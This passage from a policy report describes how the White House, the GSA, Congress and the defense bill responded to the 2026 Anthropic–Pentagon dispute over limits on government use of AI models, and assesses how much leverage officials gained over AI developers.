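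Trump also stopped short of the Pentagon's position. He did not order agencies to designate uncooperative companies as supply chain risks or to demand "all lawful uses", as The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) pointed out. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could therefore still agree to a developer's limits.

According to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, but the memorandum is mostly about a company's ability to interfere with a system, which a limit in a contract does not provide. Read literally, it fits OpenAI, which runs and updates the safety software around its models, better than Anthropic, which can't reach a deployed Claude model at all. Officials could avoid this problem by approving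 OpenAI's updates in advance, or they could read "prevent use" to include a contractual ban. Either way, developers can learn more from the memorandum about the administration's attitude than about which terms are acceptable.

### A clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March, the date on Davies's memo, the General Services Administration proposed a much blunter rule for civilian purchases. Companies selling AI through its main purchasing program would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose". *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that this license would have overridden the companies' own terms. It gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. That company would have had to certify that the developer of its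 underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though the company had bought access under standard online terms that it could not negotiate.

Companies asked for more time to comment, and the agency held the clause back from its next contract update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. On 17 June it published a much milder draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the agency had pulled back from the sweeping license and added protections for contractors, including written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the agency ended a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it, and no final version has become public since.

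Civilian agencies buy a lot of AI, so if the March draft had taken effect, a developer that kept its limits would have lost most of its federal sales, not just its military ones. The agency backed down after ordinary objections from industry, which suggests that companies have more bargaining power when they object together than Anthropic had alone.

### Congress

Only one proposal in Congress would have directly restricted orders like Davies's. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to amend the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. A House committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

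Other lawmakers wanted to limit the military's use of AI directly. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) says the bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand later introduced a similar bill.

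If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans, every contract with an "any lawful use" clause would automatically exclude it. Developers would get the limit Anthropic wanted without asking for it, and the Pentagon would still be bound only by the law.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the annual defense bill. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin called them the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), although she voted against the bill because it did nothing about the Iran war. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the rules as less restrictive than that phrase implies. The committee emphasized human judgment and responsibility but largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the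 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. They also point to an existing law that could have avoided some of the trouble with Anthropic. In the previous year's defense act, Congress told the Pentagon to build a standard framework for assessing AI models. Testing every supplier the same way would be fairer than issuing a finding about one of them, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first full assessments aren't due until January 2028.

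In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. By early December none of these proposals had become law, as far as public records show:

| Measure | Effect on a developer's limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's memorandum | Pressure against any limit a supplier can enforce itself | In force since 5 June |
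| Civilian purchasing clause | The first draft overrode them; the second pulled back | Proposed |
| Liccardo amendment | Would have protected them | Rejected in committee in March |
| AI Guardrails Act | Would put similar limits into law | Introduced in March; the Senate committee's defense bill has related rules |
| 2027 defense bill | Would set rules for military AI, with more detail in the Senate version | Not final |
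| October Senate bill | Adds reporting and voluntary guidance | Introduced |

By mid-October, the defense bill had passed the full House but had only cleared committee in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still listed no text that both chambers had agreed on.

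### How much leverage the order created

Anthropic's own case is the clearest evidence that the order does not give officials strong leverage over AI developers. Officials used or threatened every tool they had, and Anthropic kept both limits on how its AI could be used. Its revenue kept growing in 2026, so a company with many civilian customers could survive the punishment. The threats also lost force because parts of the government still wanted its newest model. The White House reportedly approved an NSA contract for Mythos without the "any lawful use" clause.

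OpenAI's case supports the same conclusion, since the company obtained a stronger surveillance limit after Hegseth's announcement. Google accepted looser terms after the order, but it already had reasons to do so. Hegseth's January rule applied to it, its rivals were taking the work, and it had dropped its weapons pledge a year before. Google would probably have agreed to much the same contract even if Davies had never signed her memo.

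The visible evidence may still understate the effect, because a developer that decides not to ask for a limit leaves no public record. Small companies are also more exposed than Anthropic. A startup that sells mostly to the military could go out of business while waiting months for a hearing, so its founders have good reason to sign whatever the Pentagon offers. The September ruling gives them more reason to fear a designation than they had in the spring, when no court had yet upheld one.

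The Pentagon's bargaining position has also improved. In March it depended on a single model, and excluding that model's maker meant months of disruption during a war. It now has several suppliers on its classified networks, and Trump has ordered agencies to speed up buying from multiple vendors. Excluding the next developer that insists on a limit would disrupt the military much less, unless that developer sells something the others can't match, as Anthropic did with Mythos.
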